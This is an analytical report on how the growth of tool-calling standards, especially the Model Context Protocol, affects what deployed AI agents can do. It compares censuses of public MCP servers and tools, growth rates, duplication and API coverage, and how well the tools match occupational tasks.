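# How the growth of tools and integrations shapes what deployed AI agents can do

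## Agents, tools and the quantity to be forecast

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it completes the task or stops without finishing. A tool is a single operation, such as "send email" or "query database", which ordinary software carries out when the model calls it. What an agent can do therefore depends both on its model's abilities and on what its tools let it access. The model's abilities come from its weights, the trained parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, but the available tools can change whenever a bank, a software company or a hobbyist puts a new one online or withdraws an old one.

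Many forecasts of AI progress are model-only forecasts, which extrapolate only measures of the models themselves, such as test scores or the length of task a model can finish. But the tool supply (the tools that exist, work and are open to agents at a given time) has grown very fast since late 2024, and it is unclear how much accuracy a forecast loses by ignoring it.

### How a model calls a tool

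A language model on its own produces only text. That text may contain good instructions, but, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) puts it, "to actually follow these instructions you need another process". Tool calling is a convention for passing work to that process.

The convention spread after June 2023, when OpenAI added "function calling" to its API, the interface through which other programs use its models. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a developer describes each available function to the model in JSON Schema, a standard way of stating which fields a piece of structured data must contain. OpenAI had fine-tuned its models to detect when a request needs a function and to reply with arguments in the right form. If a user asks the model to email Anya about coffee on Friday, it returns a call to `send_email` with the recipient and body filled in.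 This reply does not itself send the email. The developer's own code runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which continues from there, as the software developer Willison (2023) described on the day of the release.

The model only proposes a function call, and other software carries it out. Whoever runs that software can refuse the call, log it or ask a person first. An agent without a `send_email` function can't send email, however good its judgement. A weather lookup only reads information, while `send_email` is an action tool because it changes something outside the agent. OpenAI advised developers from the start to have users confirm calls to action tools, such as those that send emails or make purchases. It also warned that a tool's output can contain instructions that the model then follows, a weakness nobody had solved at the time.

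### The Model Context Protocol, step by step

Function calling defined how a model invokes a tool, but developers still had to write the tool descriptions and connecting code by hand for each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for describing tools and connecting them to applications.

The official documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes a host, a server and a client. The host is the AI application, for example the Claude Desktop app or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, and is often a wrapper around an existing API. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to two servers runs two clients. A server for local files runs on the user's machine, while the server for Sentry,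 an error-tracking service, runs on Sentry's platform and the client reaches it over the network.

A call then goes like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tools, each with a name (say, `get_weather`), usually a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which states what arguments the tool takes and which of them it requires.
2. The host merges the lists from all its servers and puts the result before the model along with the user's request.
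3. The model picks a tool on the strength of its description and fills in the arguments, here "New York" for the location.
4. The client sends the name and the arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request, and the server does the work.
5. The result, which may be text, an image or structured data, returns through the client to the model. The model answers the user or calls another tool.

Several rules in the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), affect estimates of what agents can reach. A server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions allow, so the number of tools on a server is an upper limit, and a particular agent may get far fewer. A server may also change its list at any time. When a call fails because of bad input, such as a departure date in the past, the error message should go back to the model so that it can correct the input and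 try again. A tool that fails once may therefore still be usable. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

The July 2026 version of MCP dropped the opening handshake and the session that tied a client to one copy of the server, both of which appear in older accounts. Every request now carries all the information a server needs to process it, which Google told developers makes large services easier to run. MCP servers can offer documents and ready-made prompts as well as tools, but tools dominate. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), MCP's two inventors guessed that tool calls made up 95% or more of integrations.

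### Why a shared standard matters

MCP began in July 2024, when David Soria Parra, who worked on internal developer tools at Anthropic, was annoyed at having to keep copying text between Claude Desktop and his code editor. He told Latent Space that he knew how to build any single integration but faced an "M times N problem", in which each of M applications needs its own link to each of N services. He took the idea of a protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and they borrowed the principle from the Language Server Protocol, which had solved the same problem for code editors. Before that standard, the makers of each editor wrote their own support for each programming language, so good Java support in one editor didn't help users of another.

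With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, so the total falls from M×N to about M+N. For 10 applications and 100 services, that means 110 pieces of software instead of 1,000. An eleventh application needs one client to reach all 100 services instead of 100 new links, and a new service needs one server instead of ten links. The main selling point to software companies in Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) is that they can build one server and every compatible assistant can use it. A standard could also increase the supply of tools, because a small firm that would never have written ten integrations might well write one.

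The arithmetic somewhat overstates the standard's benefit, because developers would have built only the links with enough users to justify the work, not all 1,000. It also counts every server equally, whatever its quality, and leaves out the work that stays the same under any protocol. The service still needs software that can do the job, a way to check who is calling, and an owner who agrees to let agents in.

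### From plugins to a common protocol

OpenAI made the first attempt at a large catalogue of tools for a chatbot in March 2023, when it launched plugins for ChatGPT with twelve outside partners, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier. MCP later adopted a similar design. A developer supplied an API, its documentation and a short metadata file, and ChatGPT gave the model descriptions of the plugins the user had switched on. But the plugins worked only in ChatGPT. OpenAI expected open standards to emerge for this kind of interface and described its own format as an early attempt.

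Developers built thousands of plugins, but few people seem to have wanted them. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that plugins lacked "product market fit". OpenAI later asked the interview's publisher to take it down. According to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could no longer start conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April.

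Eight months later, Anthropic published *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, along with a specification, software development kits and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. At first this too produced little. In a September 2026 talk reported by the Japanese technology site ITmedia, Soria Parra recalled that tool calling was still new to models in late 2024 and that people could build little more than demonstrations. He said coding agents changed that in 2025, because compilers and automated tests could check the model's work and help it correct mistakes.

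Anthropic's rivals then adopted the protocol. OpenAI announced support on 26 March 2025, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) described as notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup competitor. Google followed within about two weeks, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025). In December 2025 MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, credit the move with securing the project's independence. They put total downloads of MCP's software kits above 5 billion.

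This history is weak evidence that a lack of tools was what held agents back, because other things also changed between the plugins and the success of MCP. Models got much better at calling tools, the format opened up to every application, and programmers found a use in which mistakes were easy to catch. We can't separate the effects of these changes by comparing the two launches.

### Deployed capability

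The quantity to forecast is deployed capability, meaning the share of real tasks that agents complete in the settings where people use them, with the access they have there. A benchmark score instead gives the share of test tasks that an agent completes with the tools the test supplies. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) point out in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* that agent benchmarks use a limited set of curated servers. MCP-Atlas, for example, has 36 servers and 220 tools. Such a test can show how well a model picks and uses tools that are already connected, but not how often an office worker's agent would have the right tool connected.

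For example, suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks when it has every tool it needs, which is the case for 40% of the tasks in some office. If it fails whenever a tool is missing, it completes 32% of the office's tasks. A better model that raises the completion rate from 80% to 90% brings the total to 36%. Keeping the old model but adding connections, so that the agent has every tool it needs for 60% of the tasks, brings the total to 48%. A benchmark would show only the improvement from the better model.

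The calculation assumes that tasks with tools are about as hard as tasks without them, which may well be false, since people probably connect the easy systems first. If "real tasks" means whatever people hand to agents, the share can stay flat while agents take on far more, because users give better agents harder work. A forecaster therefore has to set the list of tasks beforehand and keep to it.

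### Two claims about what limits agents

The claim examined here is that an external supply of tools partly sets what agents can do, so a forecast based only on models misses some of the change, in either direction. Soria Parra made a version of this claim in the talk that ITmedia covered. He observed that people in finance and accounting work across Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, internal systems and various online services. To take over such work, an agent needs both a highly capable model and the ability to access and operate those systems. He co-created the protocol that provides this access, so he is not a neutral source. But he does not treat tools as a substitute for better models. In his account, better models let agents move from coding into other office work, which made connections more important.

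The rival claim is that connectors will stop mattering. A connector is a tool or set of tools built for one service, with or without MCP. A general-purpose tool, such as a web browser, a command line or control of a screen, works with many services without being built for any of them. If a model can operate the same web page as a human clerk, nobody needs to write a connector for that page, and the number of connectors is a poor guide to what agents can do. On this view, a model-only forecast is nearly sufficient.

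The plugin era offers an early hint in its favour. Willison wrote that he used ChatGPT's browsing and code-running modes every day but had not kept using any third-party plugins. This is one expert user's habit, and it covers only part of the question. OpenAI said that the 2023 browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and that the code ran without internet access. These modes could help someone read and calculate, but they could not book a table or pay a bill, as several of the plugins were meant to do.

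The two claims lead to different predictions about what happens when a service that an agent can already reach through a browser gets a good connector. If the rival claim is right, an agent with a strong enough model will complete about as many tasks as before. If it completes appreciably more, the supply of connectors still matters to some extent. Even if the rival claim is right and agents can do without connectors, they will still need permission to use a service, including an account, a password and a site that does not block them.

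To match a supplier's invoice to an order and then pay it, an agent needs access to the mailbox where the invoice arrives, the accounting software that holds the order, and the bank that makes the payment.

To estimate how many jobs of this kind agents will complete, a forecaster first counts the tools offered since 2024 and removes those that do not work or that duplicate others. Tests then show how well models use the remaining tools, and whether a browser or a command line would have worked as well. The growth of the usable supply depends largely on people outside the AI laboratories: software vendors with reasons to open their services, platforms that block agents or charge them, and companies that decide which internal systems an agent may enter. Tools that take actions need a separate estimate, because a bank that lets an agent read a balance may not let it send money. Tools that AI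 systems write themselves also need a separate estimate, because they could break the trend that the count relies on. The forecaster can then combine the trend in tools with the trend in models, and ask how much regulators and laboratories could achieve by controlling access.

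## Counting the tools on offer since 2024

Any count of tools depends on the unit. Suppose a programmer publishes one MCP server with eight tools and updates it three times, and three directories list it. A researcher could correctly record one server, three listings, four versions or eight tools. Published totals for 2026 range from about 19,000 to more than 1.3 million, largely because researchers chose different units and looked in different places.

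### Four censuses of public tools

The most useful record over time is Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server", and added the servers listed by Smithery, a commercial directory. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred (bookmarked), then used a language model to check that each remaining project was a server. Stein kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

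Stein's growth curve dates every tool to the day its server was created. Stein collected each server's description only once, in October 2025 or February 2026. A tool added in September 2025 to a server created in December 2024 would therefore appear on the curve in December 2024, which makes the early counts too high. But the curve also omits servers that were deleted before Stein collected the descriptions, which makes the early counts too low. It's hard to say which error is larger.

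The AI company Cohere made a broader count in *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), which covers 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers. Its researchers collected these from seven public directories in May 2026. They took the tools' names and descriptions from the listings, and counted a server only once if it appeared in several directories.

Tang and colleagues found 414,733 entries in 17 directories. They discarded entries whose code was missing, empty or only documentation, which left 368,754 listings. Merging the listings that pointed to the same code repository (a project's folder on GitHub) left 124,267 projects, or about three listings per project. One Chinese directory, mcpmarket.cn, had 134,905 valid listings, more than the number of distinct projects in all 17 directories. The project count is imperfect because it treats copies of a server at new addresses as separate projects and a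 repository that holds thirty servers as one. The researchers then searched the source code for the patterns programmers use to register tools. They extracted 1,328,233 tools from the 110,482 projects covered by their search, which handled seven programming languages.

The fourth census counts repositories, not tools. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, ran 24 search terms on GitHub on 14 June 2026. Their count includes software that uses MCP as well as servers. The searches returned 325,580 hits but only 148,919 different repositories, since one repository can match several terms. Removing those that were empty, had no code or showed no recent activity left 131,727. The last filter removed the most, keeping only the 33,319 repositories with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes). Requiring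 all three would have left 3,703.

In a manual check of 380 of the surviving repositories, 96.8% were judged to be genuine projects rather than toys. Few toys got through the filter, but the check didn't measure how many working servers were among the 98,408 repositories that the filter removed. A server that one person wrote in a weekend may still work well.

### Why the tool counts are not a time series

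Putting these totals in date order does not give a reliable growth rate. The rise from Stein's 177,436 tools in February 2026 to Cohere's 696,291 in May would mean that supply doubled every month and a half. But Stein excluded every project without a star, and Cohere reports no such filter, so the second study would have found far more servers even if nobody had published anything in between.

The way researchers extract tools matters about as much. A fourth method appears in Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, which drew servers at random from MCP's official registry, tried to start them, and asked those that ran for their tool lists. Dividing tools by servers gives a different average for each method:

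| Source | Where the tool list came from | Servers | Tools | Tools per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Directory listings | 123,069 | 696,291 | 5.7 |
| Stein | Project descriptions | 19,388 | 177,436 | 9.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | Source code | 110,482 | 1,328,233 | 12.0 |
| Afsar | Running servers | 195 | 2,766 | 14.2 |

Tang and colleagues found nearly twice as many tools as Cohere in a similar number of servers, probably because directories and project descriptions often leave tools out. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Afsar's 195 servers, for example, are all packages for one programming environment. Source code can also contain tools that a programmer wrote but never switched on.

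Reported sizes can differ even for a single dataset. MCPZoo, a collection of servers that researchers assembled for security testing, has 113,927 servers according to Tang and colleagues, 64,611 according to Afsar and 56,053 distinct ones according to Cohere. They may have used different editions, or some may have counted before removing duplicates and others after.

Cohere's comparison with MCPZoo gives a rough estimate of the number of public servers. Cohere's dataset contains 85% of the distinct servers in MCPZoo. If MCPZoo's servers were a random sample of all public servers, Cohere would have found about 85% of the total, which would be about 145,000. They are not a random sample, because servers that are easy for one collector to find are probably easy for another. The true total in May 2026 was probably higher.

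### The official registry

A single official list should avoid some of these problems. MCP's maintainers opened one in preview in September 2025 and let anyone build a compatible sub-registry (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found 72,606 records for 21,643 servers, because each new version of a server adds a record. Counting records would therefore overstate the number of servers more than threefold. The registry's format also has no field for a server's tools, so it can be used to count servers but not tools.

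Afsar counted the servers in the registry twice with the same program and found 16,548 on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. At that rate the registry would have reached Kraishan's figure around 9 August, so the two researchers' counts agree. The latest count, from *Which MCP servers are actually installed?* by the small tracking site AgentMarketIndex, is 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026, after removing duplicates. It includes a handful of entries from another source, and the site describes its method in less detail than Afsar does.

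Registry growth probably overstates the growth in supply. According to Stein, the official registry was about a tenth the size of Smithery in February 2026. Many servers that joined it during the summer may already have been on GitHub or in other directories for a year.

The mix of servers is also shifting toward remote ones. Between Afsar's two sweeps, servers available only over the internet grew by 70%, from 7,057 to 12,004, while those available only for local installation grew by 26%, to 10,530. Remote servers are harder to count because their operators can switch them off at any time. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four searches for internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026, which found 640 different servers across 972 sightings. The number of confirmed servers fell by more than a third within 72 hours, between two of the searches. Meanwhile, the list of candidate addresses grew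 by 18% in six days, mostly because search services were catching up with servers already online, according to the study.

### Downloads and calls

These totals don't show whether anyone uses the tools. One indicator of use is downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build servers and the applications that connect to them. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put monthly SDK downloads at more than 90 million in November 2025 and more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Stein tracked downloads of the servers, which rose from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, though only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures. Servers from registered companies provided about 5% of all the tools but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads over the whole period.

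Many downloads involve no human decision. Stein explains that the figures count installations, including those a coding agent makes when it sets up a server on a new virtual machine. A company whose agents start on fresh machines a thousand times a day can therefore generate a thousand daily downloads from one decision to use a tool. The figures also leave out copies that a company keeps on its own systems, ready-made connectors that people switch on in Claude's web app, and remote servers, which need no installation. As remote servers become more common, downloads cover a shrinking share of use.

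AgentMarketIndex's ranking shows that install counts can be misleading for individual servers. Only 24,806 of its 78,140 listings name a package whose downloads the site could read. Those packages had 99 million installs in 30 days, and ten listings accounted for 65% of them. Two of the ten, `color-space` and `e2e`, are generic packages that software unrelated to MCP also installs, and together they had 6.9 million installs. Lower in the ranking, two Amazon servers each have 1,289,880 installs, presumably because both listings name the same package.

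Calls are a better measure of use, but companies rarely publish call counts. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 were at 98 times their January level and more than doubled in August alone. The foundation, which has an interest in MCP's success, gives no absolute number for ChatGPT, so the January base may have been tiny. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find in ChatGPT at the time, and a single request can produce several calls. For example, a request to prepare for a meeting may involve checking a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. One absolute figure in the report comes from Resend, an email service, whose MCP calls doubled between July and August and passed one million a month.

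Researchers could also look at which servers programmers have set up. *MCP-Eco* (2026) is a dataset that links servers to the software projects whose configuration files name them. A project may configure a server and never call it, though, and the paper advises analysts to distinguish configuration from use.

### How fast supply doubles

*How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of Stein's study, reports that the number of public tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000 over the last year. This is a 35-fold increase, or 5.1 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 35), so the number doubled about every 2.3 months. The study itself dates the two counts to January 2025 and February 2026. If they are 13 months apart, the doubling time is 2.5 months.

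The other series give quite different results:

| Measure | First count | Last count | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools (Stein) | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 (February 2026) | 2.3–2.5 months |
| Filtered GitHub repositories (Chidambaram and colleagues) | about 16,800 (end of 2025) | 33,319 (14 June 2026) | 5.5 months |
| Official registry (Afsar) | 16,548 (14 July 2026) | 24,135 (22 August 2026) | 2.4 months |
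| Official registry (Afsar, then AgentMarketIndex) | 24,135 (22 August 2026) | 78,140 (5 December 2026) | 2.0 months |
| Monthly server downloads (Stein) | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million (February 2026) | 1.7 months |
| Monthly SDK downloads (Soria Parra and Delimarsky) | 90 million (November 2025) | 700 million (November 2026) | 4 months |
| ChatGPT's MCP calls (Agentic AI Foundation) | 1 (January 2026, as index) | 98 (August 2026) | 1.1 months |

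The first count for repositories follows from the finding by Chidambaram and colleagues that 49.5% of their 33,319 repositories dated from 2026.

Stein's series begins two months after MCP's release, when almost no tools existed, so the 2.3-month doubling time is an average over a period that includes the launch. Monthly figures from Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that growth then slowed. Programmers created 2,144 of the filtered repositories in April 2025, and between 1,190 and 1,800 a month for the rest of the year. Steady additions like these produce linear growth. If the total had kept doubling every 2.3 months, monthly additions would have grown about eightfold between May and December. The number of tools could still have grown faster than the number of repositories if newer servers had more tools each, but they probably didn't have eight times as many.

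A second wave began in January 2026 and peaked in March with 4,026 new repositories, after which the monthly figure fell by about 15% a month. Part of this fall is an artefact, because a repository created in May had only a few weeks to collect three stars or 50 commits before the June search, while one from 2025 had many months. But even if creation had stayed at the March peak until the search, the doubling time would drop only from 5.5 to about 5 months. Some of the wave was also mass-produced. One account published 295 repositories that appear to come from a template, and 67 accounts with at least ten repositories each supplied 4.9% of the total.

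Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Under Stein's definition, there were 177,000 tools in February 2026. A year later there would be more than 6 million if the number doubled every 2.3 months, but about 800,000 if it doubled every 5.5 months. For the first half of 2026, I'd put more weight on a doubling time near 5 months, because the repository series does not start from zero and applies one method throughout.

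The published counts don't show whether the registry's faster growth since July reflects a new acceleration or older servers joining the list late.

Counting errors distort a growth rate when they change over time, as happens with filters that recent projects haven't had time to pass, registries that are still filling up, and download counts that miss a growing number of remote servers. A directory that always lists each project three times has a total three times too high, but its doubling time is correct.

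### Supply outside the public MCP counts

Companies also build MCP servers for their own systems and never publish them. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) notes that private, corporate and invite-only registries cannot be found through public interfaces. Cohere suspects that these hidden servers tend to handle back-office work, which would make public counts a poor guide to the tools that office workers' agents have. Nobody has published a count of the hidden servers, so forecasters can treat the public total only as a lower limit on the number of tools that exist.

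Public servers can also offer a connection well before most people get it. For example, Stein's data include an unofficial Google Calendar server that a programmer put on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude about four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT after about eight months, in August.

MCP is only one way to give an agent a tool. AgentMarketIndex lists 78,140 MCP services and 136,559 that use x402, a standard for charging agents per request over cryptocurrency networks. The site has no payment receipts for any individual service, so the larger count is weak evidence of how much the services are used. Developers also write custom integrations for single applications and publish "skills", which are instructions for workflows that combine several tools. Adding skills to a count of tools would count some abilities twice.

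There seems to be no comparable census of skills, chatbot app directories, or public APIs, but one study indicates how much of existing APIs MCP servers don't yet cover. Mastouri and colleagues, cited by Chidambaram and colleagues, examined 116 official MCP servers and found that 89% relied at least partly on an existing web API. The median server offered tools for only 19% of its API's operations. An agent that can write and run code may be able to call the rest directly if it has an account with the service.

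## Working out how much of the count is usable

A public tool adds to what agents can do only if it works, does something other tools don't already do, and covers the part of a service that a job requires. The 2026 totals include near-empty projects, eighteen tools for sending Gmail messages, and official servers that leave out most of what the vendor's software can do.

### Empty and neglected projects

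For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 16,950 server entries from six directories in the summer of 2025 and kept only 8,060. They discarded the other 52% as placeholders with empty descriptions, unchanged copies of other projects, unaltered templates, or projects without runnable code. About 60% of PulseMCP's entries survived, but only 26% of MCP Market's. In a manual check of 500 entries, their filter identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy. It may still undervalue small projects, because it marks down those with fewer than five source files, and a useful server can fit in one.

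The paper describes many of the discarded projects as abandoned, but MCP was less than ten months old when the data collection ended. Few of them could have been excluded for going 12 months without a change, so most had probably never worked. The paper also reports that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, which is longer than the protocol had existed. Some of these may be older programs that someone later listed as servers, but the figure is too odd to rely on.

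The share of recently updated servers is more useful. Guo and colleagues found that 40.9% of the valid servers had updates in the previous 90 days. In Tang and colleagues' 2026 collection, 39% to 48% of projects had recent updates, depending on the group. A project without updates may still work. A tool that converts units can run for years without changes, while one that wraps a vendor's API stops working when the vendor changes the API.

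Tang and colleagues also set aside 271,427 tools, about 20% of their total, because these tools lacked a list of inputs or a readable description, which a model needs to choose a tool. The program that read the source code may have missed some descriptions, so the true share is probably a little lower.

### Many tools for the same operation

Tang and colleagues then sorted the tools into capabilities, which are groups of tools that perform the same operation on the same kind of resource. They used a language model to propose categories from samples of tools and test them on other samples, and a text-matching method to place most of the rest. This grouped 953,172 tools into 58,915 capabilities, or about 16 per capability. Sending an email through Gmail, for example, is one capability with 18 tools from different servers, some of which had not been updated for more than a year.

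According to the study, 98.5% of public tools have at least one alternative. The other 1.5%, about 14,600 tools, are each the only one that provides a particular capability, and together they account for 24.8% of all capabilities. An agent that lost a tool at random could almost always find another, but each of these capabilities would be lost if the project behind it shut down. These projects were slightly more likely to have been updated recently (47.5%) than projects whose capabilities all have alternatives (39.3%).

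Some of the alternatives would be useless in practice because tools can share a capability even if they connect to different providers. A company that keeps its books in one accounting program, for example, can't use a tool built for another. The sorting also contains errors. In a check of 200 tools, a second language model judged that 87% had been assigned to the right capability and 85% of the pairs it compared were interchangeable. Two of the researchers labelled half of the sample and agreed with the model about 95% of the time.

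Duplication varies by field. Software development tools cover 8,213 capabilities, and the five most common account for only 3.3% of the tools. Mathematics tools cover 154, and the five most common account for 34.6%. A new mathematics tool is therefore more likely than a new software development tool to duplicate an existing one.

### How much of a service the tools cover

An official server may work well but offer only a small part of the vendor's product. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 official servers from a July 2025 list with the vendors' own API specifications. The servers had tools for 1,013 of the 6,966 operations in the specifications. A few servers covered nearly everything, which raised mean coverage to 32%, well above the median of 19%.

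Coverage falls as the API gets larger. For APIs with 25 operations or fewer, median coverage was 68%, but for those with more than 300 it was 6%. GitHub's server had 51 tools for an API of over 600 operations, and Slack's had 8 for more than 200. The biggest services, which many companies depend on, therefore tend to have the largest gaps.

Averaged across vendors, the tools covered 38% of operations that only read data, 28% of those that create or change it, 20% of those that delete it, and about 5% of those that handle logins and permissions. Mastouri and colleagues interpret these differences as deliberate curation by developers, since a uniform cut would have affected every type of operation equally. An agent is therefore more likely to be able to look up a record than to correct it.

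A server that covers 19% of a service's operations may cover a larger share of the work people do with it. Changing an obscure setting counts as much in this measure as sending a message, and developers presumably started with the operations people use most. If a fifth of the operations account for most of what people do with a service, the median server may be adequate for ordinary jobs. Weighting each operation by how often people use it would help, but vendors rarely publish those figures.

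### Installs of a few packages

Among the listings with install counts on AgentMarketIndex in December 2026, the top 200 had 85% of the installs. The other 24,606 shared about 15 million installs in 30 days, or roughly 600 each. Browser Use, a package that lets an agent control a web browser, had 8.1 million, more than half the combined total for all the listings below the top 200. The two most-installed listings were for Storybook and Firebase, which programmers use to build websites and apps.

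These install counts are flawed, so the exact shares deserve little weight. A tool that nobody installs is also still available to an agent that needs it. But heavy use exposes faults, and most listed tools have had little use. The number of listings could double without changing the tools that most agents have.

### Which work the tools cover

Cohere tested whether public tools can carry out work that people do in their jobs. For each of its 696,291 tools, it found the closest task in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked a language model whether the tool performs that task. A tool failed if it only gave a worker information or handled one step in a process that a person still coordinates. About 18,000 of the tools, or 2.6%, passed.

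These tools match 1,380 different tasks, about 15% of the tasks in O\*NET that software could perform. Of the 923 occupations, 419 have no tools. Graphic designers have some of the best coverage, with tools for 11 of the 15 tasks that software could do. But more than a thousand of the tools matched to graphic design perform the same task, "Use computer software to generate new images".

A more lenient test gives wider coverage. Stein assigned each tool to its nearest O\*NET task without requiring it to complete the task. Under this test, 2,060 tasks had at least one matching tool, even though Stein's sample was about a quarter the size of Cohere's. Only 766 tasks had ten or more tools, and Stein warns that matches to individual tasks are less reliable than matches to broad fields.

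Cohere calls 2.6% a floor because its data leave out the servers that companies build for their own systems. It argues that the count can be too low but not too high. That claim is too strong, because the language model judged tools by their names and descriptions, so a tool with an exaggerated description would still pass. Adding the private tools would also raise the percentage only if they passed the test more often than public ones. They might if, as Cohere suspects, they are used more for the back-office work that O\*NET describes.

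Agents combine tools, which is the bigger problem with using 2.6% as a measure of what they can do. Cohere grouped the tools that failed into 1,136 categories of work. In 693 of these, the tools do work smaller than an O\*NET task. Another 411 cover several tasks or join them into a workflow, such as collecting, organising and analysing meeting transcripts. Only about 3% of the categories describe work with no counterpart in O\*NET, and most of that is managing agents.

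Paying a supplier's invoice, for example, takes separate tools for the mailbox, the accounting software and the bank. Each tool handles only one step, so it would fail Cohere's test, but an agent with all three could do the whole job. Agents could therefore probably complete a much larger share of the recorded tasks with public tools than the strict test indicates.

Even with a wide supply of small tools, an agent may be able to complete only a modest share of jobs, because it needs every tool a job requires. Suppose a job takes four tools and each has an 80% chance of existing. If those chances are independent, all four exist for only 41% of such jobs.

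Cohere also compared the tools developers have built with the results of WORKBank, a survey covering 65 occupations that asked workers which tasks they wanted to automate and experts which tasks AI could perform. The tools follow the experts' judgments and bear no relation to the workers' wishes. Technical feasibility is therefore a better guide than worker demand to which occupations will get public tools next. Private tools may follow a different pattern, because a company that builds for its own staff can ask them what they need.

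The number of tools for an occupation is a poor guide to which parts of the job they cover. Cohere ranked the tasks in each of 178 occupations from routine to specialised, and found that occupations with many tools were no more likely than others to have tools for their specialised work. In computing and healthcare, the tools tend to perform the more specialised tasks, though the healthcare result is based on only five occupations. In legal, sales and production jobs, they mostly perform routine ones.

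### The dispute over software's share

Two of the censuses seem to disagree about what most tools are for, largely because they define the categories differently. Stein puts 67% of tools in software and IT, while Tang and colleagues report that 85% serve fields other than software development.

| | Stein | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tools classified | 177,436 | 953,172 |
| Basis of the categories | Work tasks in O\*NET | Categories used by MCP directories |
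| Number of top-level categories | 12 | 18 |
| Software category | Designing, implementing and maintaining IT systems | Software development |
| Share of tools in that category | 67% | 15% |

Stein's category is very broad and includes search and security tools. Tang and colleagues define software development narrowly and put infrastructure, artificial intelligence, data, the web, security and tooling in separate categories. Adding infrastructure, which holds 11.3% of their tools, brings the technical share to at least 26%, and the other five categories would raise it further. A tool that runs a database query would probably count as IT work for Stein and as data for Tang and colleagues.

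The samples differ too. Stein's requirement that GitHub projects have a star probably favours programming tools, since GitHub's users are mostly programmers. Tang and colleagues had no such filter. Nobody seems to have applied both classifications to the same tools, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain if someone did.

Stein's figure supports the claim that most public tools do the kind of work IT staff do. Cohere's larger collection also supports it, since computing accounts for most of the tools there that match any occupation. But human labellers found Stein's categories hard to apply. They agreed with the language model on 78% of tools, and their agreement with one another scored only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

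The figure from Tang and colleagues supports the narrower claim that relatively few tools are specifically for writing software. It doesn't justify their conclusion that MCP is no longer primarily for developers, because developers are also the likely users of many infrastructure, data and security tools. Their classification is better suited to finding substitute tools and counting distinct operations.

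Neither classification records who uses a tool. An accountant's agent may need web search as much as a programmer's does, but Stein would count the search tool as IT in both cases. Technical work does seem to make up a larger share of use than of supply. IT servers account for 90% of the downloads that Stein measured and about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, which also counts remote servers. For a forecast of office work, the number of tools outside IT may matter more than their share. Stein found about 58,000 such tools, including almost 32,000 for business management, finance and customer service.

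### From 1,000 tools to distinct capabilities

The results from Tang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many distinct, maintained capabilities a given number of tools represents. The calculation below scales their whole collection down to 1,000 tools, keeping the proportion of duplicates the same. A random sample of 1,000 would contain many more distinct capabilities, because it would rarely include two tools for the same operation.

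| Step | Number left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in source code, with each project counted once | 1,000 | Starting point |
| Tools with a readable description and list of inputs | 796 | Measured |
| Tools that fit a defined capability | 718 | Measured |
| Distinct capabilities | 44 | Measured |
| Capabilities with a recently updated tool | 18 to 39 | Depends on assumptions |

The last step depends on how often a capability's tools go out of date together. About 11 of the 44 capabilities rest on a single tool. If 47.5% of those tools have recent updates, 5.2 remain. The other 33.4 capabilities have several tools each. At worst, all of a capability's tools come from one project. Since 39.3% of projects were recently updated, 13.1 of these capabilities would remain, bringing the total to about 18. At best, each of them has at least one recently updated tool, and the total is about 39. If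 each had tools from three projects that went out of date independently, the total would be about 31.

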